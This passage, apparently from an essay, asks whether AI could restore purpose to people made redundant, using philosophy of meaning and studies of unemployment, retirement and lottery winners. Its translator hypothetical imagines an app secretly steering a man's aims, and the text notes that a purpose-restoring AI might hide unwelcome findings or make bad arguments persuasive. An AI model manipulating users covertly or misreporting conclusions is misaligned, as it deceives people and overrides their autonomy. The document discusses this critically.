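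Weijers tried to remove status quo bias. His students advised a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. About 55% said that Boris should choose the machine, compared with the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers broke down the difference of roughly 40 percentage points. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger accounted for 12, and Boris's divided past accounted for another 12. Status quo bias therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but probably not most of it.

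It may not even be a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people reasonably want to keep particular things, such as their friends and their home. Weijers tested this by asking 140 Americans whether it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% said yes. Among 101 others who read that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% said yes. For many people, then, much of the appeal of reality is the people in it, though the remaining 32% would have stayed outside even without them.

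Nozick's experience machine and the ones Weijers described all offered more pleasure than reality. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) told 81 people that someone called Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality. Seventy-three chose reality for him, and seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake not to have offered "no difference" as an answer. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

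When two lives are equally happy, even someone who thinks reality matters only slightly would choose the real one, so the choice can show that people value reality but not how much. Weijers's experiments suggest that many people would give up reality for enough happiness. These results don't settle what is good for anyone, since most people could be mistaken, and Weijers himself concludes that his version gives no strong evidence for or against the idea that only experiences matter. De Brigard takes a bolder position than he used to in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. However, those users know they are in a virtual world, and the people they meet there are real.

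That difference matters because an AI could give someone a purpose without deceiving them. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested a case closer to this one by replacing the machine with a pill that changed how people felt but not what they perceived. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Someone who took such a pill would see the world accurately but have feelings that didn't fit it. The same could be said of someone whose sense of purpose an AI had raised directly, and people seem about evenly split on whether they would want that.

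### A translator with four treatments

Imagine a man who has spent twenty-five years translating Hungarian novels into English. Publishers now use an AI that produces a better translation in an afternoon, and he no longer sees any point in getting up. Suppose an AI could give him back an equally strong sense of purpose in four ways.

In the first case, the AI counsels him. It asks what he misses, and he says reading slowly. After some weeks he decides to start a group that reads Hungarian poetry in the original. In the second case, the AI changes his surroundings by setting up a yearly contest for people who translate difficult poems without machines. He knows that no publisher wants the translations.

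The third treatment is hidden from him. An app he uses for company keeps turning the conversation to his grandmother's dialect, which has few speakers left and which nobody has recorded. He starts compiling a dictionary and believes the idea was his own. In the fourth case, he agrees to a change in his brain that makes him love nothing more than copying out his old translations by hand. The table shows what four accounts imply about the cases, including the achievement account, on which only difficulty and competence matter.

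| How the AI acts | Subjectivism | Objectivism | Hybrid view | Achievement account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsel: he starts a poetry group | Meaningful, because he cares about it | Meaningful, because he helps others to understand good poems | Meaningful, because he cares about something of worth | An achievement if running the group well is hard for him |
| Surroundings: he enters a contest | Meaningful | Meaningful as creative work, though nobody needs the result | Meaningful for the same reason, since he also cares | A clear achievement, because the work is difficult and he does it well |
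| Hidden influence: he compiles a dictionary | Meaningful, though perhaps not if he would reject the aim on learning its source | Meaningful, because the dictionary preserves knowledge | Meaningful, because he cares about that knowledge | A clear achievement, because the research is his own |
| Brain change: he copies old work | Meaningful, as for Taylor's Sisyphus | Little or no meaning, because the copies add nothing | Little or no meaning, because the copying isn't worth his devotion | A small achievement at most, because copying takes little skill |

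On the objectivist and hybrid views, the brain change does badly mainly because of what it led him to do with his days, and much less because of how he came to do it. If the AI had made him love compiling the dictionary, his work would have to count as meaningful on the objectivist view and could on the other three. If it had counselled him into copying out his old translations, the objectivist and hybrid verdicts would be as harsh as before.

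Truth begins to matter if the AI lies to him. Suppose it sends him admiring letters from readers of his contest poems, and the readers don't exist. His skill is as real as ever, so the lie makes little difference on the achievement account. An objectivist can still see worth in the poems, but none in the pleasure he thinks he has given. For a subjectivist, he has lost nothing if meaning is a matter of feeling fulfilled, but he has lost a great deal if it requires getting what he cares about, because he cares about reaching readers.

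None of the four accounts makes consent a condition of meaning, so the hidden influence meets their conditions nearly as well as the counsel does. Many people will find this result wrong. One explanation is that the app has wronged him without making his life less meaningful. A friend who secretly arranged for him to meet his future wife might owe him an apology, but the marriage would be no less real. The comparison is limited because the friend doesn't go on managing the marriage, while the app might steer him for years.

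Frankfurt's account suggests a practical test, telling the translator what happened. The aim has become his own if he is annoyed but still wants to finish the dictionary, but not if he feels that somebody has been living his life for him. The test would be much less useful after the brain change, because the treatment might have determined his answer as well as his desire. His consent beforehand gives some protection, but he consented when he saw no point in copying, and the treatment removed the outlook that made him best placed to object.

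### Whether psychology could answer nihilism

Suppose the translator has become a nihilist. He feels empty, and he also believes that nothing is worth doing, in his life or in anyone else's. A skilled AI might cure the emptiness in a month, and he might stop believing in nihilism at the same time. But the cure would have changed him without affecting whether nihilism is true, just as a drug that stopped him believing the climate was warming would not cool the planet.

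Taylor's subjectivism complicates this comparison because it makes meaning depend on what a person wants, which the temperature doesn't. If subjectivism is true, a treatment that made the translator care about what fills his days would give his life meaning. But the treatment wouldn't refute nihilism. A nihilist denies that caring about something is enough to make a life meaningful, and only an argument for subjectivism could show that the nihilist is wrong.

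Psychologists might try to discredit a man's belief in nihilism by showing that he holds it only because he is depressed. That would give him good reason to distrust the belief, but it wouldn't answer the arguments for nihilism. If treatment alone then led him to believe that life is worthwhile, he would have a similar reason to distrust that belief.

Some philosophers think a cure could take away the right response. Weinberg (2022), in *Replies to Critics*, defends her earlier argument that life has no ultimate meaning and that people should be very sad about this. By ultimate meaning she means a point to the whole effort of leading a life, not the everyday meaning of a friendship or a job. If she is right, a treated person who felt no sadness would be like someone who couldn't grieve for a friend because of a drug. A doctor might still prescribe the drug if the grief made it impossible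 to live, and Weinberg's conclusion doesn't imply that people should be sad all day.

Thomas Nagel drew a calmer conclusion in his 1971 paper *The Absurd*. People take their lives seriously but can also see that they have no final justification for doing so, and Nagel thought life is absurd because they do both. He rejected the argument that human lives are too short or too small to matter, since a pointless life would still be pointless if it lasted for ever. He also saw no need for despair, because if nothing matters, then that fact doesn't matter either. He thought irony was a better response.

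If nihilism in its strongest form is true, nothing is worth doing, including facing the truth about nihilism. Someone who has recovered, like the translator, would then have no reason to regret the cure. Weinberg can resist this argument because she denies only ultimate meaning, and can still say that seeing one's situation clearly is worthwhile.

The truth would matter more to him if nihilism were false, because some things would then be worth doing and others not. A treatment that merely made everything feel worthwhile would hide the difference from him. He might spend thirty years copying out his old translations when he could have compiled the dictionary. So a cured person has more to lose by being wrong about what is worth doing than by being wrong about nihilism.

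The translator's new sense of purpose might also fade, since he could step back from his new life as he did from his old one. An AI could prevent this for certain only by removing his ability to step back, which would make him Wolf's diminished Sisyphus. Nagel thought that a mouse's life isn't absurd, because a mouse can't look at itself from outside. In *The Reading Selection from Le Mythe de Sisyphe*, Albert Camus similarly says that the myth is tragic only because its hero is conscious. Frankfurt would consider losing the ability to step back an enormous loss, since he thought people need it to care about anything.

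People may be able to live contentedly without claiming that their lives have value. Westphal and Cherry (1991) argue against Nagel in *On Value and value* that a person of integrity need not make any such formal claim, so the view from outside has nothing to negate. The translator might step back, see that Hungarian poetry doesn't matter to the universe, and return to his poem because he had never supposed that it did. An AI could perhaps help him reach that attitude by talking to him, and he would need no false beliefs to keep it. But a committed nihilist would still say that the poem wasn't worth his time, and the translator would need philosophy to answer that.

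An AI that reasoned better than any philosopher might find a mistake that everyone had missed in the arguments for nihilism. It could show, for example, that value doesn't depend on God or an immortal soul, or that objective values are no stranger than mathematical truths. Its argument would then give people who followed it a reason to give up nihilism, as well as causing them to stop believing it.

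It is less clear that any argument could settle the matter for everyone. Mathematicians usually agree about what counts as a proof, but people who disagree about value often disagree about where an argument may begin. Wolf starts from cases, such as the pot smoker and the man who copies *War and Peace*, and a nihilist can deny that they show anything. A system with superhuman insight might find a starting point that no reasonable person could reject. It might also find that there isn't one, or that the nihilists are right. An AI designed to restore people's sense of purpose would be poorly suited to report either result, because doing so could work against that goal.

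People would also need some way to tell whether an AI had given them good reasons to think life was worth living or had only changed how they felt. An AI that knew a person's mind well enough to lift their mood could probably make a bad argument feel convincing. If the argument were short enough, the person could check it or ask people who had never used the system to check it. But if it ran to thousands of pages that no human could follow, they would have to trust the AI, and their confidence that life was worth living would be only as justified as that trust.

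Even a sound argument that he understood might leave him numb, because people can accept that something is worth doing and still not feel it. He would then have a better reason to want the other kind of help, a treatment that made the dictionary feel worthwhile. Before he heard the argument, that treatment might have deceived him, but once he had good grounds for thinking the dictionary was worthwhile, it would bring his feelings into line with the facts.

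## What unemployment does to people, and why

For almost a century, researchers have studied people who lost their jobs, and have found that they tend to do badly. Their unhappiness may not predict how people would feel after AI, because unemployment can take away more than a person's purpose. Unemployed people also lose income, and they live among neighbours who think that healthy adults ought to work. If machines did nearly all the work, people might keep an income and their neighbours might change their minds, so it matters whether the harm comes mainly from losing purpose, income or social approval.

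### Jahoda and Fryer

In the 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian town that had lost its industry in the Depression. One woman longed to go back to the factory, only partly for the wage. "Stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive," she said (quoted in Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*). Jahoda later wrote that unemployed people don't enjoy their extra leisure, but become disheartened and lose their self-respect and their sense of time.

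Her theory of latent benefits grew out of this study. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* lists five. A job structures the day, the week and the year, and brings regular contact with people outside the family. It gives a person status and an identity, requires them to be active, and gives them a collective purpose by linking them to goals beyond their own. Employers don't set out to provide these benefits, and people take jobs because they need the wage. People who no longer needed a wage would have to find the benefits elsewhere.

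Only collective purpose is close to purpose in the ordinary sense of having an aim, but the two differ. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) describes collective purpose as the sense of being useful to other people. An unemployed man who spends his days building a boat for himself has an aim, but the work doesn't make him useful to anyone else.

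The psychologist David Fryer thought Jahoda had overlooked the obvious explanation, that unemployment hurts mainly because it makes people poor and poverty restricts their agency. Someone who can't be sure of next month's rent can't plan a future worth having. On this account, the man may give up on his boat and lose his purpose because, without an income, he can't afford the timber.

Creed and Macintyre (2001) tested the two theories together by asking 248 unemployed people about their well-being, their financial strain and each of the five latent benefits. Financial strain predicted well-being best, as Chan and colleagues report. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. Both theories therefore seem to be partly right. However, the study measured people only once, so it can't rule out that the causation runs the other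 way, since depression may make people feel broke and useless.

Social contact may have failed to predict well-being because unemployed people don't always lose it. Chan and colleagues cite European surveys in which unemployed people saw their friends about as often as other people did, and some saw them more. But they gave up clubs and expensive outings, apparently because they were short of money, as Fryer would expect.

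Paul and colleagues pooled many studies and found that employed people reported more of all five latent benefits than unemployed people did. People outside the labour force, who neither have a job nor are looking for one, came in between. This slightly weakens the idea that only a job can supply these benefits. Retired people, for example, seem to get more structure, status and company than people who are looking for work.

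### How much harm it does

According to *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment*, two meta-analyses have linked unemployment to poorer mental health. The one by Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser is a standard reference in the field. In a survey of European men aged 50 to 62, 27% of the answers from unemployed men suggested depression, compared with 11% of those from employed men.

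Part of that gap exists because people in poor mental health are more likely to stay out of work. Many studies that follow the same people find that those who remain unemployed get only slightly worse over time. Plant closures are better evidence because a factory that shuts down dismisses its healthy workers along with the ill ones.

Chan and colleagues report that workers in Denmark who lost their jobs in plant closures were 79% more likely to die in that year than they would otherwise have been, and 11% more likely even twenty years later. They were also at greater risk of suicide, and of death or hospital treatment for traffic accidents, alcohol-related disease and mental illness. Few people of working age die in any one year, so even a 79% increase means a small number of extra deaths. But the effect lasted for twenty years, and because Denmark has a generous welfare system, destitution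 is unlikely to explain all of it.

Money still makes a difference. In another study of plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Savings protected the Americans but had no detectable effect on the Europeans, who had stronger public support. Within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk. These findings support Fryer, although Americans and Europeans may also differ in how much they think a person ought to work.

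*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) describes an earlier study that helps explain why unemployment lowers life satisfaction but hardly affects daily mood. Long-term unemployed people felt sadder than employed people during similar activities, but they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. In other studies, however, life satisfaction stayed low for as long as people were out of work.

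People have to compare their life with some standard to rate it as a whole. A low rating could mean that they lack something they need, as Jahoda thought, or that they are failing to live as they think an adult should. Two groups of economists have tried to separate these possibilities by studying people whose standard changed while their life stayed the same.

### Retiring from unemployment

Retiring doesn't change how much free time someone has if they have already been out of work for years. Hetschko and colleagues used a German survey that interviews the same people every year to compare 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment with about 2,100 who retired from a job.

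The people with jobs rated their life satisfaction at 7.2 out of 10 on average, both before and after they retired. Among the unemployed, the average rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when they retired and stayed near that level. After retiring, 43% of them gave a higher rating, but 27% gave a lower one. The average gain was about a sixth of the usual spread in scores. That is similar to the advantage of meaning-centred therapy over supportive therapy in the larger cancer trial, though the two studies measured different things and the German retirees had no therapy.

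Hetschko and colleagues explain the gain with the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's theory that people benefit from living up to the norms of their group. An unemployed man of 59 belongs to a group whose members are expected to work. When he retires, he joins a group that isn't expected to work, so he meets its norm without doing anything differently.

The effect could also have come from the retirees' incomes, which rose by about 6%, or from no longer having to look for work. But after allowing for income, health and job search, men with no earlier spell of unemployment still gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from jobs. Women in the same position gained almost nothing extra, although women who had also been unemployed earlier in life did benefit. German rules also let many unemployed people over 58 draw benefits without having to accept job offers, so some were already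 free of that pressure before they retired. Hetschko and colleagues also report a larger gain among people who retired for reasons outside their control, which makes it less likely that the effect came from people retiring when their lives were already improving.

They conclude that the norm is "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment, and that time structure, activity and social contact hardly matter in the long run. This goes too far, because they assumed that the retirees' routines stayed the same without measuring those routines. A man who feels entitled to his free time may start getting up earlier and seeing more people.

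Another of their results is puzzling. Among people who still had a job three years before they retired, average satisfaction was 6.3 in that last year of work, just under 6.3 while they were unemployed, and 6.6 after they retired. In these raw averages, satisfaction barely fell when people lost their jobs, so its rise at retirement can't simply have been a recovery from that loss. Perhaps many of them already knew they were about to lose their jobs, or had never liked them much.

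### Pension ages in ten countries

In *Why life gets better after age 50, for some*, van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues (2022) studied unemployed men who did not retire. Most European countries set an early retirement age, the youngest age at which people can draw a pension. For these men, it ranged from 56 to 64, depending on country and year of birth. An unemployed man of 60 had passed it long ago in France, but in Germany he often had three years to wait.

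Around this age, men's peers begin to retire, and it becomes more acceptable for a man to be at home on a weekday. Van de Kraats and colleagues therefore compared how depression changed in unemployed men who had passed this age and in those who had not. They counted a man as unemployed if he worked less than ten hours a week and drew neither a pension nor disability benefit. All the men stayed unemployed by this definition, so none of them gained by finding a job or starting to draw a pension.

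Depression fell by 15 percentage points more among the men who had passed early retirement age than among all those who had not. When the comparison group included only men whose early retirement age was 63 or 64, the difference was 23 points. In this second comparison, the researchers could confirm that depression had followed a similar path in both groups beforehand. The effect grew from 18 points at first to 37 points after four or five years.

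The largest of these figures can't mean that depression simply fell by 37 points, because only 27% of the men's answers suggested depression in the first place. The figure is a difference from a comparison group, so either the comparison group got worse over the same years or the estimate is imprecise. The more cautious estimate of 15 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, is still a large effect.

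Wachtel's University of Southern California article, *What happens when society stops expecting you to work?*, misstates two of the paper's findings. It gives the gap in depression between unemployed and employed men at 50 as 23 points. In the paper that gap is almost 20 points, and 23 points is the estimated improvement after the early retirement age. Wachtel also writes that unemployed men were more than twice as likely to report symptoms as people who had lost a spouse. The paper reports only that the estimated effect is larger than the 10-point difference in depression associated with being widowed.

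Several checks suggest that the norm was responsible. Employed men, who already met it, did not become less depressed when they passed the age, and neither did men on disability benefit, whom few people expect to work. The unemployed men didn't receive more in benefits after passing it, and the effect was about the same in richer and poorer households, which counts against financial security as the explanation. They also didn't take more part in clubs, volunteering or other social activities. But more of them began to describe themselves as retired, although they had no pension. Women showed no clear gain, but their results are hard to interpret because unemployed women were already improving before they reached the age.

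These men felt better even though they hadn't gained a job, more money or a busier social life. Nothing in the study suggests that they had found a purpose either, though it didn't measure this. The depression questionnaire includes items about hopes for the future and interest in things, but none about purpose. If the men had been depressed mainly because they had nothing to aim for, it is hard to see why other people's retirement would have helped.

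Other research suggests that norms matter. In Britain, unemployment did less harm to people who had an unemployed partner or many unemployed neighbours. Chan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which unemployment was associated with a greater loss of well-being in countries with a stronger norm to work. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from pension ages, because places with high unemployment or a strong work ethic differ from other places in many ways.

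### Work and cash in a refugee camp

In the pension studies, people came to see their joblessness differently without getting work. Hussam and colleagues tested the reverse by giving work to Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh. The refugees have no legal right to work, and only 11% of those in the study had worked in the previous month. Many asked for *haather kaaj*, something to keep one's hands busy.

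The researchers randomly divided 745 people into three groups. One group got a small weekly fee for answering a survey. Another got a much larger weekly fee of 450 taka (about $5.30) for the same survey. The third earned about the same amount by working, usually three days a week for about two and a half hours a day. They walked round their part of the camp four times each working day and recorded on picture sheets what their neighbours were doing. The researchers told them that accurate records would help aid organisations improve their services.

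After eight weeks, the workers scored 0.21 units higher than the control group on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and three other measures. The cash group scored only 0.06 units higher than the control group, a difference that could have been due to chance. The workers also fell ill less often and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Life satisfaction, though, rose significantly in both groups.

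At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week. About 70% were willing to do it for nothing, and most of those turned down 200 taka for an easy survey in order to work unpaid. That was slightly more than the average refugee had in savings. (The abstract puts the share who gave up the money at 66% of the workers, but the detailed results put it at 55%.)

Work also compared well with counselling. The job reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations. At about the same time, another trial in the camps gave Rohingya mothers 44 weekly counselling sessions, which reduced their depression by 0.15. The groups differed, since most of the workers were men, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that psychological skill alone can make up for having nothing to do.

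It is less clear why the job helped. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that company or relief from boredom explained it. Workers who received a calendar of their working days in advance did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week, which suggests that routine was not a large part of the job's appeal. The clearest change was in how people ranked their own value to their family. Men who worked ranked themselves higher, while men who received the same money without working ranked themselves slightly lower. Their sense of their value to the wider community changed much less, although the work was meant to benefit it.

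That pattern fits a norm that men should earn their family's living. But a norm that attached only to having a job would not explain why workers who were still employed felt worse with each day since they had last worked. Doing the work seems to have mattered as well as having a job.

The experiment gives some support to the proposal that AI arrange surroundings where effort matters. The job made people feel better, even though outsiders had designed it partly to test whether it would and everyone knew that a lottery had assigned it. However, the workers had reason to think that someone would use their records. Under deep redundancy, an AI offering a job like this would have to admit that it could count the neighbours better itself.

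### If nearly everyone were out of work

Jahoda's theory leads to the most pessimistic forecast. If people need what jobs provide, then taking jobs away from everybody harms everybody, even if their neighbours are also out of work. Some of the latent benefits might be easy to replace. For example, people would find company more easily during the day if the whole town were free. Collective purpose would be harder to replace, because it depends on somebody having a use for what the group does.

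On Fryer's account, mass unemployment would be a disaster if it made people poor, but it might do little harm if everyone had a secure income they could live on. A payment that a government might cut next year would not be enough, since people couldn't plan around it. The refugee experiment is hard for Fryer's account to explain because money alone did so little. His defenders could point out that eight weeks of cash gives nobody a secure future, but the job lasted no longer than the cash.

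The norm explanation is the most hopeful, because it predicts that the harm would shrink as joblessness spread. It also implies that a psychologist, human or artificial, might be treating individuals for a problem that comes from a social norm. A good counsellor could help one unemployed man stop thinking of himself as a failure, but a lower pension age could do the same for thousands of men who never saw a counsellor. Attitudes may also change well before nearly everyone has stopped working. In the ten-country study, unemployed men already felt much better four or five years after the early retirement age, when the proportion of men who had retired was only about 20 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been.

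But norms can outlast the jobs that created them. The Rohingya men had been in the camps for about two years, among other people without work, and they still seem to have judged themselves by what they earned. If AI took a third of all jobs, people without work would live among neighbours who still had it, and the norm might hardly weaken. Those neighbours could suffer too. In some studies, employed people's well-being fell when unemployment rose around them, perhaps because they feared for their own jobs.

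In Denmark, job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high, whereas the British research found that it harmed psychological well-being less in such places. Having many unemployed neighbours may make a person feel less ashamed, but high local unemployment also makes it harder to find another job.

Retirement may also be a special excuse for not working, because many people think of a pension as something they earned by doing their share. A 25-year-old whom no employer had ever needed could not think of his free time that way. Society might come to excuse him too, as it once excused aristocrats, but the pension studies can't show that it would, because they followed people over 50, most of whom had already worked.

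None of these studies was designed to measure whether people had an aim that gave direction to their lives. They give good reason to think that poverty and shame cause much of the misery of unemployment, and a society could reduce both without giving anyone a purpose. They are much weaker evidence about people who are comfortable and respected but no use to anyone. An unemployed man in Marienthal, for example, could still be useful by mending a neighbour's roof that would otherwise have leaked.

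## Retirement, lottery wins and guaranteed income

Retired people come closer than the unemployed to being comfortable, respected and no longer needed. They usually have a pension, and few people think less of them for not having a job. Some lottery winners never need to earn again, and a guaranteed income gives people a little of the same freedom. Poverty and shame explain much less of how these groups feel, so if purpose depends on being needed, there should be some sign of that among them.

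### How people fare after they retire

Most retired people say they are doing well. Chan and colleagues cite American surveys in which over 90% of retirees were satisfied with their lives, a share that has barely changed in decades. The meta-analysis *Does retirement trigger depressive symptoms?* combined 60 datasets covering 557,111 people and found that retirement was associated with about a 17% lower risk of depression. But the results varied between datasets far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular person will do.

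In *Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process*, the psychologist Mo Wang (2007) looked for patterns behind such averages. He followed two samples of about a thousand American retirees each. Psychological well-being hardly changed for about 70% of them. About 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5% improved, often because they had left stressful or unhappy jobs.

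Wang found no group that got worse and stayed worse. But Chan and colleagues note that his samples included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring, which leaves out many of the sickest. Research from other countries is also less reassuring. *Well-being trajectories and dynamic resource shifts in the transitions of retirement* (2025) followed 1,329 people in Taiwan and found that satisfaction rose in one group but started low and fell in another, which had worse health and less money. It also describes an Australian study in which 28% of retirees began satisfied but gradually became less so, and another 18% began dissatisfied and declined further. In a German study, 15% became much more satisfied when they retired. Many of them had been unemployed beforehand, which fits the other German evidence that a pension relieves people of the shame of having no job.

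*Retirement and life satisfaction among middle-aged and older adults*, a study of 532 retirees in Singapore, found a group whose satisfaction fell even after allowing for the effects of ageing. That adjustment matters because illness and the loss of friends can also cause a slow decline in old age. Compared with the group whose satisfaction rose, these retirees had less support from other people, were more prone to negative emotions and had higher incomes. Money evidently didn't protect them, and perhaps some of them had given up better jobs.

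### Whether retired people lose their purpose

Few researchers have asked retired people about purpose as well as satisfaction. Wood and Pachana (2025), in *The Role of Meaning in the Retirement Transition*, searched for studies published since 2000 and found only 30, six of which followed people over time. Most of the 30 didn't report whether participants had chosen to retire.

The older evidence suggests a small loss of purpose after retirement. A 2002 meta-analysis of 2,858 people by the psychologist Martin Pinquart found that retired people reported slightly less purpose. *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020) found a similar gap between fully retired and working people in a sample of 558 in Hawaii, but no difference between those who had partly retired and those still at work.

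These studies compare people who had retired with people who hadn't, and the two groups may have differed before anyone retired. Someone who is ill, recently widowed or tired of life is more likely to retire and more likely to report little purpose. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) addresses this problem by using American pension rules. Americans can draw a reduced state pension from 62 and a full one from between 65 and 67, depending on when they were born. Many people retire at those ages because the money becomes available. People aren't especially likely to fall ill or lose a spouse on reaching 62, so if purpose suddenly changes at that age, retirement is the most likely reason.

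The researchers had data on 8,113 people, who rated statements such as "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life" on a scale from 1 to 6. In a simple comparison, retired people scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than workers of similar age, which matched the old result. When the researchers compared the same people before and after retiring, the gap shrank to 0.08. When they isolated the retirements that the pension rules had caused, retiring instead raised purpose by 0.32 standard deviations, or about 0.3 points on the six-point scale. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.07 to 0.57, and the gain was clear only in the first four years.

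This method works only if reaching pension age affects purpose solely by getting people to retire. In the ten-country study of unemployed men, those men became less depressed around pension age without drawing a pension, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. But employed men in the same study didn't improve when they passed that age, and Yemiscigil and colleagues excluded the unemployed from their sample, so the problem is probably small.

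A more important limit is that the estimate covers only people who retired because a pension became available. Compared with the whole sample, those who did so at 62 were 44% less likely to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, 36% less likely to have a degree and 48% less likely to have had above-median earnings. A surgeon who loves her work and carries on until 75 does not affect the estimate. The meta-analysis and the newer study may therefore both be correct, but for different people. Retirement probably restores some purpose to people whose jobs provided little, but it may well reduce it for those who found a lot of purpose in their work.

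If so, machines that took over the dullest jobs might benefit the people in those jobs, as long as their income continued. People with absorbing jobs would have more to lose, and the pension study can't show how much.

### Leaving by choice

Chan and colleagues report that between 20% and 30% of workers feel they had no choice about retiring, usually because of ill health, a lost job or a relative who needed care. Across several countries, these workers have worse physical and mental health than those who retired willingly, even after researchers allow for differences in health, income and type of job. In *Involuntary Retirement and Depression Among Adults*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2022) pooled studies that followed 14,604 people and found that those forced to retire had a 31% higher risk of depression than those who stayed at work.

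Something other than the lack of choice may explain the harm of involuntary retirement. A builder who retires because of a bad back still has the bad back afterwards, and a survey question about his health won't capture every way it affects his life. People who retire willingly often do so because they want to do something else, such as spend time with their family or take up an old interest. It is hard to tell whether the choice or the plan protects them. The plan may well matter more for their sense of purpose, since it gives them an aim that other retirees still have to find.

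Workers who lose their jobs to AI would be at a disadvantage on both counts. They wouldn't have chosen to leave, and many would have made no plans, because they expected to work for another twenty years.

### Mental decline and volunteering

Retirement also seems to reduce people's mental ability. The economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different pension rules and concluded that early retirement causes a significant drop in mental ability. According to Chan and colleagues, later studies in the United States and Britain confirmed this, and other research suggests that men decline more than women. The usual explanation is that people lose mental abilities they stop using.

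A retired man could be content while his memory declined, and a survey of life satisfaction would not detect the decline. But he would gradually become less able to learn a language, run a club or manage his own affairs. Memory decline after retirement is some of the best evidence for Danaher's comparison of agency to a muscle, although memory tests measure agency only indirectly.

The decline isn't inevitable, because people can exercise their minds without a job. Chan and colleagues cite studies linking volunteering among older people to better mental ability, better health, higher life satisfaction and a greater sense of purpose. The benefits appear with as little as one hour a week and increase only slightly beyond two hours. They are greater when people do several kinds of voluntary work and feel appreciated for it. The Taiwanese study also found that volunteering was important for satisfaction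 after retirement.

Two hours is less than 2% of the time a person is awake in a week. If so little is enough, people might need far less than a full-time job to feel useful, and a society with little necessary work could share it out widely. The Rohingya refugees who benefited from their job also worked only seven or eight hours a week. However, most research on volunteering is observational. Healthy, sociable people with a strong sense of purpose are probably more likely to volunteer in the first place, so the true effect may be smaller than it looks.

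More responsibility isn't always better, either. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health than those who don't, but being a grandchild's main carer often brings stress and lower well-being, especially for grandfathers. A grandfather who has to get a six-year-old to school every morning is needed, but he may still be worse off than a neighbour who takes her grandson to the park on Sundays.

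Hobbies, particularly active ones, also seem to help, even if nobody needs the result. Chan and colleagues link them to better mental health and slower physical and mental decline. This is encouraging for people who expect games and pastimes to replace work, though health and mood are only indirect evidence about purpose.

### Lottery winners

For many years, the best-known evidence about sudden wealth was a study that the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published in 1978. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the people who hadn't won, and they took less pleasure in everyday things like talking to a friend. Many readers concluded that people soon get used to anything, so wealth can't make them happier for long.

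The study was far too small to support that conclusion. With 22 people in each group, researchers would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation nearly two times in three. The winners did rate their happiness slightly higher. The study also measured people only once, so it couldn't show how anyone had changed. The popular claim that lottery winners in the study were no happier than accident victims is wrong, because the accident victims were clearly less happy than the other two groups.

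The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a much better study in 2020. They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw and compared those who had won large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing. Because the draw decided who won, later differences were probably due to the money. The big winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain lasted for over a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Much of the gain in life satisfaction seemed to come from greater satisfaction with their finances.

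So wealth can make people more satisfied with their lives for a long time, perhaps without improving their mood much. We can't tell from either result whether the winners had more purpose. Their working lives give some indirect evidence, because most of them had the chance to stop working.

Chan and colleagues report that between 85% and 89% of lottery winners in the main American and Swedish studies kept working. Rather than quitting, many of the Swedes took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. By one estimate, winners' lifetime earnings fall by about 11% of their prize money because they work less.

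Chan and colleagues take these figures as evidence that work has value apart from the pay. But a winner who keeps her job also keeps her salary, so she has a financial reason to stay. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in today's money, or about $16,000 a year over 25 years, which few people would want to live on.

One of the American studies is a better test because the average prize was $7.2 million. Those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, more than enough to retire on. But if 85% to 89% of the winners kept working, those who quit must have won around $20 million on average. A few huge jackpots could account for that figure, but it still suggests that people's willingness to keep working depends partly on how much they have won.

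The winners who kept working may have needed something that work gave them, or they may have been following a norm that people their age should work. A man of 40 whose friends all have jobs might find it awkward to say that he doesn't work. Older winners were more likely to stop, which fits the norm, but their money also had fewer years to last. Winners with psychologically rewarding jobs were more likely to stay, and the norm can't easily explain that because it applies just as much to boring jobs.

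Both explanations are probably partly true. To separate them properly, researchers would have to study lottery winners who lived among people without jobs. Research on pension ages comes closest, and there the norm had a large effect.

### What workers would accept to leave their jobs

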